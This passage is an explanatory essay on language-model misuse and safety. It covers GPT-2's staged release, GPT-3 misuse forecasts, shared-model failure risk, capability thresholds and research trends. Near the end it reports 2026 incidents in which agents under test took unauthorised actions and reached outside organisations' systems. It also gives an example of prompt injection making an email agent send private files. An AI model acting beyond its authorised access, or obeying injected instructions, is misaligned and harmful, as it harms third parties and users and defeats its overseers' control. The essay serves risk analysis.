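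Their other question, whether an attacker has an easier route, still applies. A jailbreak that extracts information available in any library gives the attacker nothing new, so a high success rate on harmful-sounding requests may overstate the danger. The question also applies to altered pictures aimed at vision-language models, since an attacker can often just write the instruction on the picture. Subtle changes are more useful if a person will look at the picture first, but even then the attacker can usually choose the picture, which only has to look normal.

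### GPT-2 and staged release

Besides jailbreaks, which make a model break its developer's rules, developers had to consider people who would use a model working as designed to write convincing text for bad purposes. OpenAI made this concern public on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which announced GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model with 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training code and dataset, and released only a version about 8% of the full model's size.

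OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language in large quantities. Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model. The delay was meant to give people time to discuss the consequences.

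In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release. It published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with selected partners for study. It released the second-largest in August and the full model in November. OpenAI used size as a rough measure of danger, judging the risk of misuse to be higher for the 345-million-parameter model than for the smallest and substantially lower than for the largest.

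In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Governments have to restrict the first kind, but he argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He also thought GPT-2's text was too incoherent for direct misuse, and worried that secrecy would spread to other laboratories. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the belief that access to AI is always good.

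OpenAI's prediction that others could copy GPT-2 came true within months. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience in language modelling trained and released a model of the same size before OpenAI released its own. The computing time would have cost about $50,000, and their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. They argue that withholding a model so easy to copy gave little protection, and that defenders could use a released model to detect machine-written text.

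When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported what it and its partners had learned:

- People gave the text of the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The next two sizes down scored 6.72 and 6.07, so the last step up in size added little.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.
- A detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone. Text from larger models was harder to detect.
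- OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

The last finding doesn't settle the argument, because one would expect the same result if the danger had been exaggerated, if the delay had worked, or if GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI also noted that it couldn't see every threat.

Staged release has practical limits too. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing their access if they published unflattering results.

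### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI discussed how people might misuse the model, who might do so and what incentives they would have. Its list of harmful uses included fraudulent academic essays, abuse of legal processes and the invented stories that fraudsters use to win someone's trust. Many of these uses had required people who could write well, and a good enough model would remove that obstacle.

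OpenAI monitored forums where people discussed disinformation, malware and fraud to see who might want to misuse GPT-2. It found plenty of discussion of the model after its release, but few experiments and no successful use. OpenAI also asked professional analysts about state-sponsored groups, which don't discuss their plans in public. The analysts had seen no change in how those groups operated, and thought language models might not yet justify a large investment because their output was hard to control.

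OpenAI expected malicious users' interest in language models to depend on how reliable the models were. If a program writes 10,000 social media posts and 1% are incoherent, only 100 are bad, but someone has to read all 10,000 to find them. That limits how far the operation can grow. OpenAI predicted that researchers would eventually build models consistent and controllable enough to interest malicious users more.

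This was a sensible forecast of a problem that accuracy tests can't measure. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more reliable for everyone, including people who use it for fraud. A developer can't fix that by reducing errors, because the model is correctly following their instructions.

### Many products built on one model

GPT-3 also made it practical to build many products on one model. Bommasani and colleagues warned that systems adapted from a foundation model inherit its flaws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the warning to agents. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and share their security flaws.

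Sharing a model doesn't necessarily create more flaws, but it makes products fail together. Suppose five companies each use a different model, and each model independently has a 10% chance of a certain flaw. The chance that all five products have it is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of flawed products is 0.5 in both cases.

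The same people may also be harmed by every system. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines whether people who get a bad result from one system tend to get bad results from others, and finds that sharing training data appears to make this worse. Using different suppliers may help less than the calculation suggests, because their models aren't fully independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that separately developed models may process information in similar ways and share vulnerabilities. Attacks transferred between models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which supports this.

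However, a shared model can be repaired in one place. When a company fixes a model it runs on its own servers, every product that uses the model gets the fix at once, without any work by the smaller firms that built those products. A large developer can also afford better security staff than most of its customers.

The reply works well for hosted models but less well for models with public weights, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded and fine-tuned. A repair can also break a product that relied on the old behaviour. Unannounced updates protect users, but Rando and colleagues say they also make research hard to reproduce.

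### Higher stakes with more capable models

As of 2020, OpenAI had found no successful misuse of its language models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used AI to do much of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

Critical is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. It describes the harm a model could help someone do, and doesn't measure how hard the model is to jailbreak. The two combine roughly as

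$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{harm per success}$$

If a new model halves the success rate of attacks but each success can do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as high for the same number of attempts. Greater resistance to attacks therefore doesn't make a model safer overall if its abilities grow faster. Rando and colleagues similarly warn that rare successes matter more as models become more capable.

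OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents under test had reached the systems of outside organisations. These raise a different concern because the agents took unauthorised actions while working on tasks their testers had set, without any outside attacker writing a hostile prompt or poisoning the training data. A jailbreak filter wouldn't detect such behaviour, although limits on what an agent can reach would still help.

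### Deployment or size?

*Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey by Ma and colleagues, reported a surge in academic research on the safety of large models since 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Its first version covered 390 technical papers, over 60% of them on language models and image generators. Roughly 234 of the papers (60%) dealt with attacks and 156 (40%) with defences. Ma and colleagues call for more work on defence.

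The survey included only work on large models, most of which were new, so its counts for the early years were bound to be low. The imbalance between attacks and defences is less worrying than it seems, because a defence is hard to trust until several people have tried to break it.

The timing supports the view that deployment drives the concern more than size does. OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, over two years before the surge began. In that time it made its models easier to use and opened them to the public, which gave attackers a reason to target them and researchers something to test. The same model also poses different risks in different products. If it only summarises email, a successful prompt injection can distort a summary, but if it has permission to send files, the injection can make it send private ones to a stranger.

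Model size also mattered, because companies deployed these models widely only once they were good enough to be useful, and scale was a large part of what made them useful. The agent incidents don't fit neatly with the view that deployment alone widened the safety question, since they happened during tests. Like deployed products, those agents had access to tools and a network. A developer can grant that access long before release, so waiting until launch to consider the risks would be too late.
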